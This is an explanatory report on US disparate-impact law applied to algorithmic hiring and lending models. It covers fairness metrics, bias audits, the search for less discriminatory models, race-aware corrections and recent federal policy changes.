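In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a moral case for comparing error rates across racial groups. Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. The balance between false positives and false negatives matters because it reflects how bad the decision-maker thinks each mistake is. Criminal courts, for example, demand strong proof because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty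 one. If an algorithm strikes a different balance for each race, someone may be giving one group's interests less weight.

The COMPAS figures show such a difference. For every 100 reoffenders it missed in each group, COMPAS wrongly labelled about 151 Black defendants and about 76 white defendants as higher risk. Screener A, by contrast, makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, so it passes Hellman's test even though it fails equalized odds.

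Hellman treats an imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof. Different base rates can also cause an imbalance, even if the decision-maker weighs everyone's interests equally. A plaintiff could therefore offer the imbalance only as one piece of evidence.

### New York City's published ratio

New York City has written a version of the ratio into law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The city's rules give one formula for tools that select or classify people and another for tools that score them:

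impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The combined figures could show a gap that would not appear in separate figures for race and sex.

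Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The company behind Screener A could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Title VII would still apply, though, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure. The audit also does not have to examine whether the tool predicts good work, or whether an alternative would cause a smaller disparity.

The scoring formula can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 500 of 1,000 Black applicants score above it, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are white and 20 are Black, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

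Few employers have published the bias audits described in New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. A tool qualifies only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

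Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but people who don't know that software scored them have little reason to complain.

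### Metrics as evidence

Metrics still have uses in court despite these problems. A plaintiff cannot prove a disparity without comparing rates, and an employer that never measures its decisions will struggle to find a problem before someone sues. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, in an opinion rejecting much of disparate impact law, accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government warned employers that the opinion was no "free pass" to stop monitoring their hiring tests.

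Watkins and Chen suggest a more faithful version of the ratio, which compares every group with the most successful one and reports the worst result:

R = lowest group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

In the example with Asian, Black and white applicants, R is 36/60, or 0.6, so it shows the gap that the earlier formula missed. They still advise against calling R "disparate impact", because the name suggests a legal conclusion that no formula can establish.

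A more useful report would give this ratio for each stage of the process, with the number of people and a range that accounts for chance. For Screener A, the range of 0.54 to 0.67 lies wholly below 0.8, which addresses both the size of the disparity and whether chance could explain it. Calculating the ratio for more than one plausible pool would also show a court how much the result depends on the choice of pool. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed something similar for European courts in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), with comparisons inside subgroups such as applicants for the same kind of job. They meant the figures to inform judges, who would still decide what was fair.

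## Does the law require a less discriminatory model when one exists?

US law can make an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory model, but as of December 2026 no general rule clearly requires developers to look for one. At the third step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff can offer such an alternative. Plaintiffs have rarely been able to find one, but machine learning has made alternatives easier to produce, which has revived an old dispute about who should search for them.

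### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models each judge eight of ten loan applicants correctly. The first wrongly rejects two Black applicants, while the second wrongly rejects one Black and one white applicant.

Equally accurate models can differ in their racial disparities because of small choices in training, such as the starting random numbers, the sample of records or the list of features. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. They don't promise a large improvement, because a model that makes few errors has few to redistribute.

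Suppose the employer that uses Screener A, the hypothetical hiring tool, retrains it and gets Screener B.

| | A, white | A, Black | B, white | B, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 500 | 300 | 440 | 360 |
| Advanced and good | 400 | 240 | 360 | 280 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 72% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | 16% | 11.4% |
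| Share of those advanced who are good | 80% | 80% | 82% | 78% |

Each screener advances 800 people, 640 of them good, and classifies 84% of all applicants correctly. But the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.60 to 0.82, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. (The remaining gap of 8 points is still too large to put down to chance, so a plaintiff could challenge Screener B as well.)

Screener B does worse than Screener A on two fairness metrics, equalized odds and predictive parity. True positive rates, which were equal under Screener A, are 21 points apart under Screener B. This puts Screener B further from equalized odds, even though the gap in false positive rates shrinks. Predictive parity, which Screener A met exactly, fails by 4 points. Screener B also advances 40 more good Black applicants and 40 fewer good white applicants than Screener A.

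Whether Screener B counts as less discriminatory depends on the definition. Caro and Nelson (2024) observe in *The Arity of Disparity* that the traditional legal analysis compares only how often groups receive favourable decisions, and by that standard Screener B is better. A comparison of true positive rates would favour Screener A. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. Screener B also fails that requirement, because its accuracy for white applicants falls from 80% to 78%.

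### How developers search

The simplest way to look for a less discriminatory model is to retrain a model many times and keep the version with the smallest disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested this method in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) by training thousands of versions and drawing up to 100 at a time. From each draw, they chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, then measured its performance on another set.

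On a dataset for predicting income, the search cut the gap by about 1 percentage point for random forests (models that combine many decision trees) and slightly improved their predictions. For single decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no significant loss of performance. For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but the predictions got worse. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it.

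Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced random retraining with a systematic search through linear models, which make decisions from a weighted sum of the features. In its basic form, their method solves this problem:

minimise the gap between groups, subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ and FPR ≤ FPR₀

Among people who would repay, FNR is the share denied a loan. Among people who would default, FPR is the share approved. The zeros mark the lender's existing model, so the alternative must make neither kind of mistake more often than that model does. Because the search is exhaustive, it can prove that no better linear model exists for the data. It found a provably best model in 14 of 18 audits. In one of the others, it cut a gap in false negative rates from 13.9% to 3.3% before time ran out. These audits compared men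 with women, or people with short and long credit files, so they don't show how much a racial gap would shrink.

Lenders generally do only a limited search for less discriminatory models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most of those who described a search said they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. That method can easily fail if the remaining features contain the same information about race. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

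### Who has to look?

Courts have given different answers since the 1970s, as Black, Koepke and colleagues recount. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer proving business necessity had to show there was no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial effect. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said it was for the complaining party to show such an alternative, but it did not need that point to decide the case.

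Congress added less discriminatory alternatives to the text of Title VII in 1991 but did not settle the question. The statute requires courts to apply the concept as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, when the law was unclear. In 2006, an appeals court still treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* The 1978 Guidelines, which the EEOC is moving to repeal, likewise call for an employer to make a reasonable search for alternatives when it validates a test. In 2013, the federal housing department instead placed the burden on the plaintiff, reasoning that neither party should have to "prove a negative".

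Black, Koepke and colleagues want courts to require, at the second step of a disparate impact case, that the company has made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. They argue that a company can't call a model "necessary" if it could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The company also has the data, code and staff to search, which an applicant rejected by Screener A lacks, and it already compares many versions of its model to find the most accurate. Under the proposal, a plaintiff could still offer an alternative at the third step if the company's search had missed it.

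The main textual objection is that Title VII requires the complaining party to demonstrate an alternative. A duty at the second step would in practice shift part of that work to the employer. Courts have also not settled whether choosing a model by comparing racial effects is itself disparate treatment.

Critics also worry that the search would never end, since one more model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. A developer may stop when

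b × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ c

where c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If training costs $50 and the company values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it may stop once the next model is likely to gain less than 0.005 points. The developer can't know that expected gain, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models already trained. In tests on credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. This answers the objection for retraining, but not for choices such as collecting new features or predicting a different outcome. A court would also have to decide who sets b, because a company that places little value on reducing disparities could stop almost at once.

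Few judgments address these questions. According to Gillis and colleagues, courts have seldom reached the third step in lending cases, and regulators' cases usually settle before then. The lenders in the interview study searched for less discriminatory models mainly because federal examiners expected it, and they worried less about private lawsuits. The interviews came before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, so lenders may now search less.

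### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has used the looser phrase "comparably effective". The Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three working standards that recur in lending. An alternative may qualify if it performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, falls within the current model's margin of error, or still outperforms an earlier version the lender used.

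The best-documented search for a less discriminatory model ended in a dispute over the margin of error. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It then tried every possible subset of the model's features, adjusted the training settings and found several alternatives with smaller disparities. Their performance was within the margin of error for Upstart's model, so the monitor considered them equivalent in performance. Upstart replied that the approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

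The monitor's standard has some logic, since Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed its model. But the standard becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller. If Screener A is correct for 84% of 2,000 people, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so an alternative with 82.5% accuracy would qualify. With 200,000 people, the margin is about 0.16 points, and the same alternative would fail.

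Many lenders accept almost no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. One participant in the interview study said modellers had called a difference of one-millionth in a standard performance score meaningful. Another complained that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% as it ages before they retrain it, yet reject a fairer model over a smaller loss. A lender could defend this on the grounds that it can't stop a model from ageing but can choose the stronger model at the start. Still, tolerating the larger loss weakens any claim that the smaller one would seriously harm the business.

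### Will the smaller gap last?

A model can look less discriminatory on past data without being less discriminatory in use. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Real models can fail in a similar but milder way when they fit the quirks of particular records too closely.

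The problem is worse in court, because a plaintiff can look for alternatives after seeing who applied. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the employer picked one at random. A year of applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. The employer could not have known this, but the new evidence is a good reason to switch now. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants. They would judge past conduct by the data available during development, but they leave open how courts should treat later data when deciding what the employer must do next.

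They also warn against penalising companies for every model they rejected. In their income experiment with random forests, the model that looked least discriminatory during selection was also the least discriminatory on new records only 30% to 37% of the time, so a company that searched honestly would often have rejected a less discriminatory one.

Gillis and colleagues found that the improvements held on separate test data in 15 of their 18 audits. This is encouraging, but the test records came from the same datasets as the audit records. On the smallest dataset, with about 200 audit records, several alternative models approved every applicant who would repay, which suggests that they fitted those records too closely. Neither study tracked a model after it was deployed.

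### What does fairness cost in accuracy?

Laufer and colleagues proved that a racial gap in selection rates is unavoidable only above a certain level of accuracy. For the hypothetical employer, a perfect screener would advance 500 white and 300 Black applicants. Making those numbers equal takes at least 200 mistakes, such as advancing 200 Black applicants whom a perfect screener would reject. That leaves 1,800 of 2,000 decisions correct, or 90%, so in theory a screener with no gap could match Screener A's 84% accuracy. But the proof assumes that someone already knows which applicants are good, and a developer may be unable to train such a screener from the data.

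Earlier studies disagreed about how much making a model fairer compromises other goals in practice. In 2017, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the COMPAS dispute to argue that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up "some degree of public safety" (quoted in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai). In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied machine learning for public policy and concluded that the trade-offs can be "negligible in practice", as Banks and colleagues note.

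Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later used the COMPAS data to train a series of models to predict whether COMPAS had labelled a defendant high or low risk. They pushed the later models in the series towards equal selection rates. Compared with the most accurate model, the one with almost no racial gap was 30.9% less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else. They argue that this loss of accuracy is misleading because the COMPAS label is a flawed measure of who will commit a crime, so departing from it may be an improvement.

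Accuracy still fell in their own check against later reoffending. Wrong predictions rose from 170 to 252 for Black defendants and from 151 to 172 for others, an increase of about a third overall. But as they point out, rearrest records are also biased, and they maintain that a fairer system can be better at predicting violent crime, which matters more for public safety. The apparent loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on which outcome is used to measure it.

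These results concern a much stricter standard than the law's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates, whereas a plaintiff only has to find a model that has a smaller disparity and still meets the business need. The searches by Laufer and colleagues and by Gillis and colleagues suggest that a modest reduction is sometimes possible without hurting the model's performance, but they give no reason to expect the same for full equality.

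### Do more accurate models widen the gap?

Banks and colleagues argue that better AI may create a tradeoff between accuracy and equality. In the civil rights era, many barriers were both unfair and irrational, so removing them helped employers choose better workers. A lending model with more data may instead detect real effects of inequality, such as lower inherited wealth, and use them to predict default more accurately. Disparities could then grow while the lender's business justification gets stronger.

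Greater accuracy can widen the gap in selection rates. The version of Screener A that met equalized odds had selection rates 12 points apart, while a perfect screener's would be 20 points apart. But a poor model can also exaggerate a real difference, and greater accuracy would then narrow the gap.

The evidence is also divided. In the experiments by Laufer and colleagues, random forests performed best and had the widest disparity on each dataset. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that their more accurate models tended to have larger gaps. But when Laufer and colleagues searched among random forests on the income data, they found versions that performed better and had less disparity.

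Another result in the COMPAS data goes against the prediction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measured disparity as a ratio, where 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.48 for the original COMPAS labels and 0.38 for the predictions of an ordinary model trained on them. A model that reproduced every label would have kept the ratio at 0.48, so in this case the extra disparity came from the model's errors.

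None of these studies followed a company as it replaced an older model with a more accurate one, which would be the most direct test. The result of that test would still depend on what the model was built to predict. A hospital program that predicted spending more accurately would still pass over sick Black patients who receive less care, while one that predicted illness more accurately could identify them.

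## May a developer use race to correct a racial disparity?

US law permits some kinds of race-aware correction and forbids others. The term here means any use of racial data to measure or reduce a disparity in a model. A developer can generally measure outcomes by race, but an employer can't set a lower passing score for one race on a hiring test. Most methods that computer scientists recommend fall between these two cases, and their legality was unsettled as of December 2026. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2022) found no case law on this exact point, and a September 2026 essay by Banks and colleagues cites no ruling on a corrected model.

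### Five techniques, from safest to riskiest

This ranking mostly follows Kim's analysis. The legal risk rises as race comes closer to deciding what happens to a particular person.

| Technique | How the developer uses race | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes by race | To compare results, without changing any decision | Low |
| Removing a faulty feature | To find the fault, then drops the feature for everyone | Low if the feature really is faulty |
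| Reweighting training data | To count some records more heavily than others | Disputed |
| Choosing between models by disparity | To compare racial gaps, then applies one model to everyone | Disputed |
| Setting a separate threshold for each race | To decide each applicant's result | Illegal for employment tests, high elsewhere |

Measuring outcomes by race does not change anyone's result. Kim cites a failed challenge to the census in which a federal court distinguished between collecting racial data and using race to classify people. Employers may still hesitate to measure outcomes. Bloomberg Government reported that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion could complicate their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

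Removing a faulty feature is also fairly safe. Kim argues that if supervisors rate Black employees below equally productive white employees, a developer can drop those ratings because white applicants have no right to an unfair advantage. Kim is equally confident that a developer can replace a faulty target, as researchers did with the hospital program that predicted spending. The risk grows when software automatically deletes features until the racial gap is small enough, because the developer may then have no reason for a deletion except its racial effect.

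Reweighting makes some records count for more during training. If a dataset has 800 white and 200 Black employees, counting each Black employee four times gives the groups equal influence. Kim sees no legal problem with oversampling an underrepresented group, which has much the same effect. Another common method gives each record the weight

P(race) × P(label) / P(race and label)

In Screener A's data, the weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.15 ≈ 1.33 for a Black applicant labeled good and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8 for a white applicant labeled good. After weighting, 40% of each group counts as good, although the records show 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. The weighting is easier to defend if the employer has evidence that the records understate Black applicants' abilities. Kim expects courts to be more suspicious of a method the more it seems designed to produce proportional results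 regardless of anything else.

Choosing between models raises a similar problem. Screener B is as accurate as Screener A but advances 60 more Black applicants and 60 fewer white applicants. An employer that switches to Screener B because it advances more Black applicants applies the same model to everyone, but its motive is racial. Banks and colleagues warn that, under the Supreme Court's recent reasoning, courts could find discrimination both in retraining on reweighted data and in switching to a less accurate model with a smaller racial gap.

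### Why separate thresholds break the 1991 ban

Setting a separate threshold for each racial group is a standard way to reach equalized odds because it can change the error rates without rebuilding the model. Suppose Black applicants score 10 points lower on a hiring test than equally able white applicants.

| | White, threshold 70 | Black, threshold 70 | Black, threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
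| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% |

With a cut-off of 70 for white applicants and 60 for Black applicants, the test meets equalized odds exactly. But a Black applicant who scores 65 passes and a white applicant with the same score fails. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting employment test scores by race or using different cut-offs for different races, a practice known as race-norming. The ban has no exception for an adjustment that corrects a known error. The employer could instead find the questions that cause the 10-point error and replace them for everyone.

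The ban may not cover every hiring model. Kim suggests that a model that reads CVs might not count as an "employment test", because it doesn't measure how applicants respond to assigned tasks. The ban also doesn't apply outside hiring and promotion. But Ho and Xiang argue in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that separate thresholds for loans would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits race-based decisions. They also compare such thresholds with the University of Michigan's former admissions system, which gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points out of 150. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003).

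### Two ideas of equality

People who disagree about these techniques often disagree about what equality requires. Under the anticlassification view, nobody should sort people by race, whatever the purpose. Under the antisubordination view, the law should stop practices that keep a racial group in a lower position, but may let people use race to undo them.

On the anticlassification view, using separate thresholds in the hiring test is wrong because two people with the same score can get different results. On the antisubordination view, the single threshold is the problem because it rejects more good Black applicants than good white ones.

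In *Parents Involved* (2007), a case about assigning pupils to schools by race, the Supreme Court doubted that officials can reliably tell good uses of race from harmful ones. Supporters of antisubordination reply that using race to dismantle a racial hierarchy is morally different from using it to maintain one. Banks and colleagues show that the Court has moved steadily towards anticlassification. In June 2026, a majority for the first time referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution".

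### The case against correction

Opponents argue that changing a decision because of its racial results is itself a decision based on race. They rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did much better than Black firefighters. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The city said it was trying to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit, but the Court ruled 5–4 that "the City made its employment decision because of race", however good its intentions. An employer may make such a decision only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, which New Haven did not have. An employer that retrains a model to shrink a racial gap in its results could face the same accusation.

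In his *Ricci* concurrence, Justice Scalia questioned whether disparate impact law is itself constitutional. He wrote that its rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they often require employers to examine racial outcomes and act on them. He argued that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government can't make employers do it either. The Court left that question open, and Scalia predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection.

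A good purpose is not enough to justify using race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a policy narrowly tailored to serve it. The Court also said that racial preferences need an end point and that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are too broad. A correction that relies on those categories for as long as a model is in use would invite both objections.

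*Callais* adds that complying with a law about racial effects might not justify using race. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's 2022 congressional map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked another majority-Black district, according to the summary of the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The state then drew a new map with that district. On April 29, 2026, the Court ruled that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) explains that the Act did not require the extra district, so complying with the Act gave the state no compelling reason to use race. The Court also narrowed Section 2, so claims now focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination.

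In its June 9 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel used these cases to reinterpret disparate impact under Title VII. It concluded that the federal guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. In its view, a disparity should lead to liability only when it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It set three limits:

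- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- A plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- A plaintiff must identify an alternative that has a smaller disparity and works just as well, including in cost.

Under these limits, a Black applicant rejected by Screener A could still offer Screener B as an alternative. But the Office would side with the employer if it was reasonably debatable whether Screener B worked as well.

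The opinion goes beyond what the Supreme Court has decided. In *Ricci*, the firefighters argued that avoiding unintentional discrimination can never justify intentional discrimination, and the Court rejected that rule as too inflexible. *Griggs* also poses a difficulty for the opinion, because the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was "at least a serious risk" of such intent.

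The Office also argues that a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites a line from *Callais* and a dissent by Justice Alito, but the Court has not adopted that rule for neutral policies. Under the rule, an employer that switched from Screener A to Screener B to reduce the racial gap would be discriminating. Yet the Office also treats refusing an equally good alternative as evidence of discrimination, and it doesn't explain what an employer with both models should do.

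### Whom the opinion binds

*The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, concludes that the Justice Department's opinion on disparate-impact liability binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it does not bind courts. The Justice Department presented the opinion as a way to let businesses "hire based on performance", and by early July the EEOC had rescinded its guidance supporting voluntary affirmative action. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders responded that employers who adopt unproven hiring practices because of the opinion could still face private lawsuits and state enforcement.

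### Does correcting a model classify anyone by race?

Kim's main reply is that most corrections do not classify people by race. Kim distinguishes between using people's race to decide what they get, which is classification, and being aware of race when designing a fair process. Justice Kennedy drew a similar line in *Parents Involved*, writing that school boards could consider race when choosing sites for new schools or drawing attendance zones. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a federal appeals court held that an employer could advertise a job nationally to attract more diverse candidates. A rejected man faced more competition as a result, but the employer had not judged him by his race or sex.

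By this reasoning, a developer who uses racial data to repair a model and then applies the model to everyone in the same way has not classified any applicant by race. The method Karvonen and Marks used to edit language models might qualify, since they needed racial data to design the edit but then applied it to every CV. But leaving race out of the final model is not always enough, because a developer who uses racial data to find proxies for race and then uses them to shut out Black applicants is plainly discriminating.

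Kim also reads *Ricci* narrowly. The Court stressed the legitimate expectations of firefighters who had spent time and money studying for an exam that New Haven had promised to use. It also wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. On this reading, an employer that corrects its model before the next round of hiring is acting like a test designer, while one that rescores this year's applicants after seeing their results is acting more like New Haven.

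Kim also argues that a rejected white applicant may be unable to prove that a race-neutral design would have produced a different result, because equally accurate models can reject different people. The argument is strongest when race influenced early choices about the data or the target. It is weaker if the employer has kept scores from both Screener A and Screener B, because the applicant can then point to the model that would have advanced them.

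*Callais* concerned voting districts and did not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. Louisiana also used race to draw the district itself, which is more direct than using race to test a model. Banks and colleagues still think the reasoning could extend to other laws. Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects, so if it could not justify using race, less explicit laws may not either.

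Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, even when a model uses race only during training or relies on proxies for it. Their essay mainly concerns government bodies, which the Constitution binds directly, but they note that courts often reason similarly under civil rights statutes. They agree with Kim that separate thresholds are legally dangerous and that *Ricci* may allow a developer to refine an algorithm. They disagree with Kim most about models that use race as one feature among many.

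In one example, a technology company's model counts elective computer science courses. The courses predict good work for most applicants but not for minority applicants, who took fewer because they felt alienated in class. A model that knows each applicant's race can give the courses less weight for minority applicants, which makes it more accurate. Kim argues that using race this way can be lawful because it doesn't consistently favour one race. Ho and Xiang doubt that courts would agree, since the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's admissions points system even though it also considered many things besides race. This is probably the hardest case for Kim, because anyone with access to the model can test whether changing only an applicant's race changes the score.

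Kim's work and Ho and Xiang's both predate *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Callais*. Kim expected the admissions ruling to apply only to higher education, but the Office of Legal Counsel has since used it against employment rules. Ho and Xiang's prediction therefore looks stronger than it did in 2020, although neither ruling decided whether designing a model with race in mind classifies anyone by race.

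### When a correction needs a defence

If a court treats a correction as discrimination, the employer may be able to defend it as voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Black workers held 1.83% of the skilled craft jobs at a plant where they made up 39% of the local workforce. The employer reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers until the shares roughly matched. The Supreme Court allowed the plan because it addressed a history of segregation, was temporary and did not unnecessarily harm white workers. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests later cases may have undercut *Weber*, but the Court has not overruled it. *Weber* gives little support for changing test scores by race, because it concerned a training programme and few companies could show such a large imbalance.

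Ho and Xiang propose a defence based on government contracting cases. Courts have let public bodies favour minority-owned businesses when strong evidence showed that those bodies had contributed to past discrimination. The correction has to match the harm. For example, if a university could show that its own past practices had lowered minority applicants' scores by an average of 20 points, it might be able to justify adding 20 points to their scores.

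Kim objects that such proof is hard to find and that public bodies won't want to collect evidence against themselves. An agency that trains a hiring model on another organisation's data would have a further problem, because it may not have caused the bias in that data. But this defence fits the Court's recent rulings better than a general appeal to diversity does, because even *Callais* left room for race-based remedies for specific past discrimination.

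## Which US laws still reach racial disparities caused without intent?

Federal law still covers unintended racial disparities in hiring and housing, but by the end of 2026 federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing it, so most new cases depend on private plaintiffs and the states. The parties in two lawsuits are now disputing whether federal law also covers such disparities in car loans, credit cards and other credit unrelated to housing.

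| Field | Basis for disparate impact | Federal enforcement, December 2026 | Can a private person sue over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The text of Title VII | Dropped | Yes |
| Housing and home loans | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Intentional discrimination comes first | Yes |
| Other credit | Disputed; the federal regulation now denies it | Dropped | Uncertain |
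| Programmes the Justice Department funds | None since December 2025 | None | No, since 2001 |

### How far an executive order can go

The retreat from disparate impact liability began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of ending such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can tell agencies which cases to bring and which regulations to rewrite, but can't repeal a statute.

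A Black applicant rejected by Screener A therefore has the same rights under Title VII as before. The applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, and can then sue without its support. But losing that support matters because the EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records during an investigation, while a private plaintiff usually can't see them until a court has been persuaded to let the case go forward.

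In every field, the government mainly argues, as it did in its June 2026 employment opinion, that liability for unintended racial disparities pushes companies to decide by race. Opponents reply that a company can defend any practice it has a good reason for.

### Programmes that receive federal money

On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Only the government had been able to enforce those provisions since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private suits, and the repeal ended that enforcement.

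For example, a police department might use a Justice Department grant to buy face recognition software that makes more false matches for Black people. Before the repeal, the Justice Department could have investigated the higher error rate as a possible violation, even if nobody intended it. Now it would need evidence of intent. Other agencies have their own Title VI regulations, so the repeal did not by itself change the rules for a hospital funded by the federal health department.

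Supporters of repeal argue that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so a regulation enforcing it shouldn't forbid more. Supporters of the old provisions answer that intent is hard to prove, so a rule about effects catches discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden. The Supreme Court left open in *Sandoval* whether the regulations can forbid more than the statute does.

### The credit rule

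The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the largest change. Its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. A lender still breaks the law if it picks a proxy to disadvantage Black borrowers, but the regulation no longer prohibits it from using postcode solely to predict default.

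The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only statements, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise is not by itself a violation. An advertising model that shows loan offers mostly in white neighbourhoods would probably not violate it either. Under the same rule, for-profit lenders can no longer limit special credit programmes to borrowers of a particular race.

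The government bases its case on the wording of the Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a June 12 opinion addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues that the text concerns a lender's state of mind and not the consequences of its actions. It adds that evidence of Congress's purpose can't overcome the text. The old regulation relied on such evidence, stating that the Act's legislative history showed that Congress wanted the approach of *Griggs* to apply to credit.

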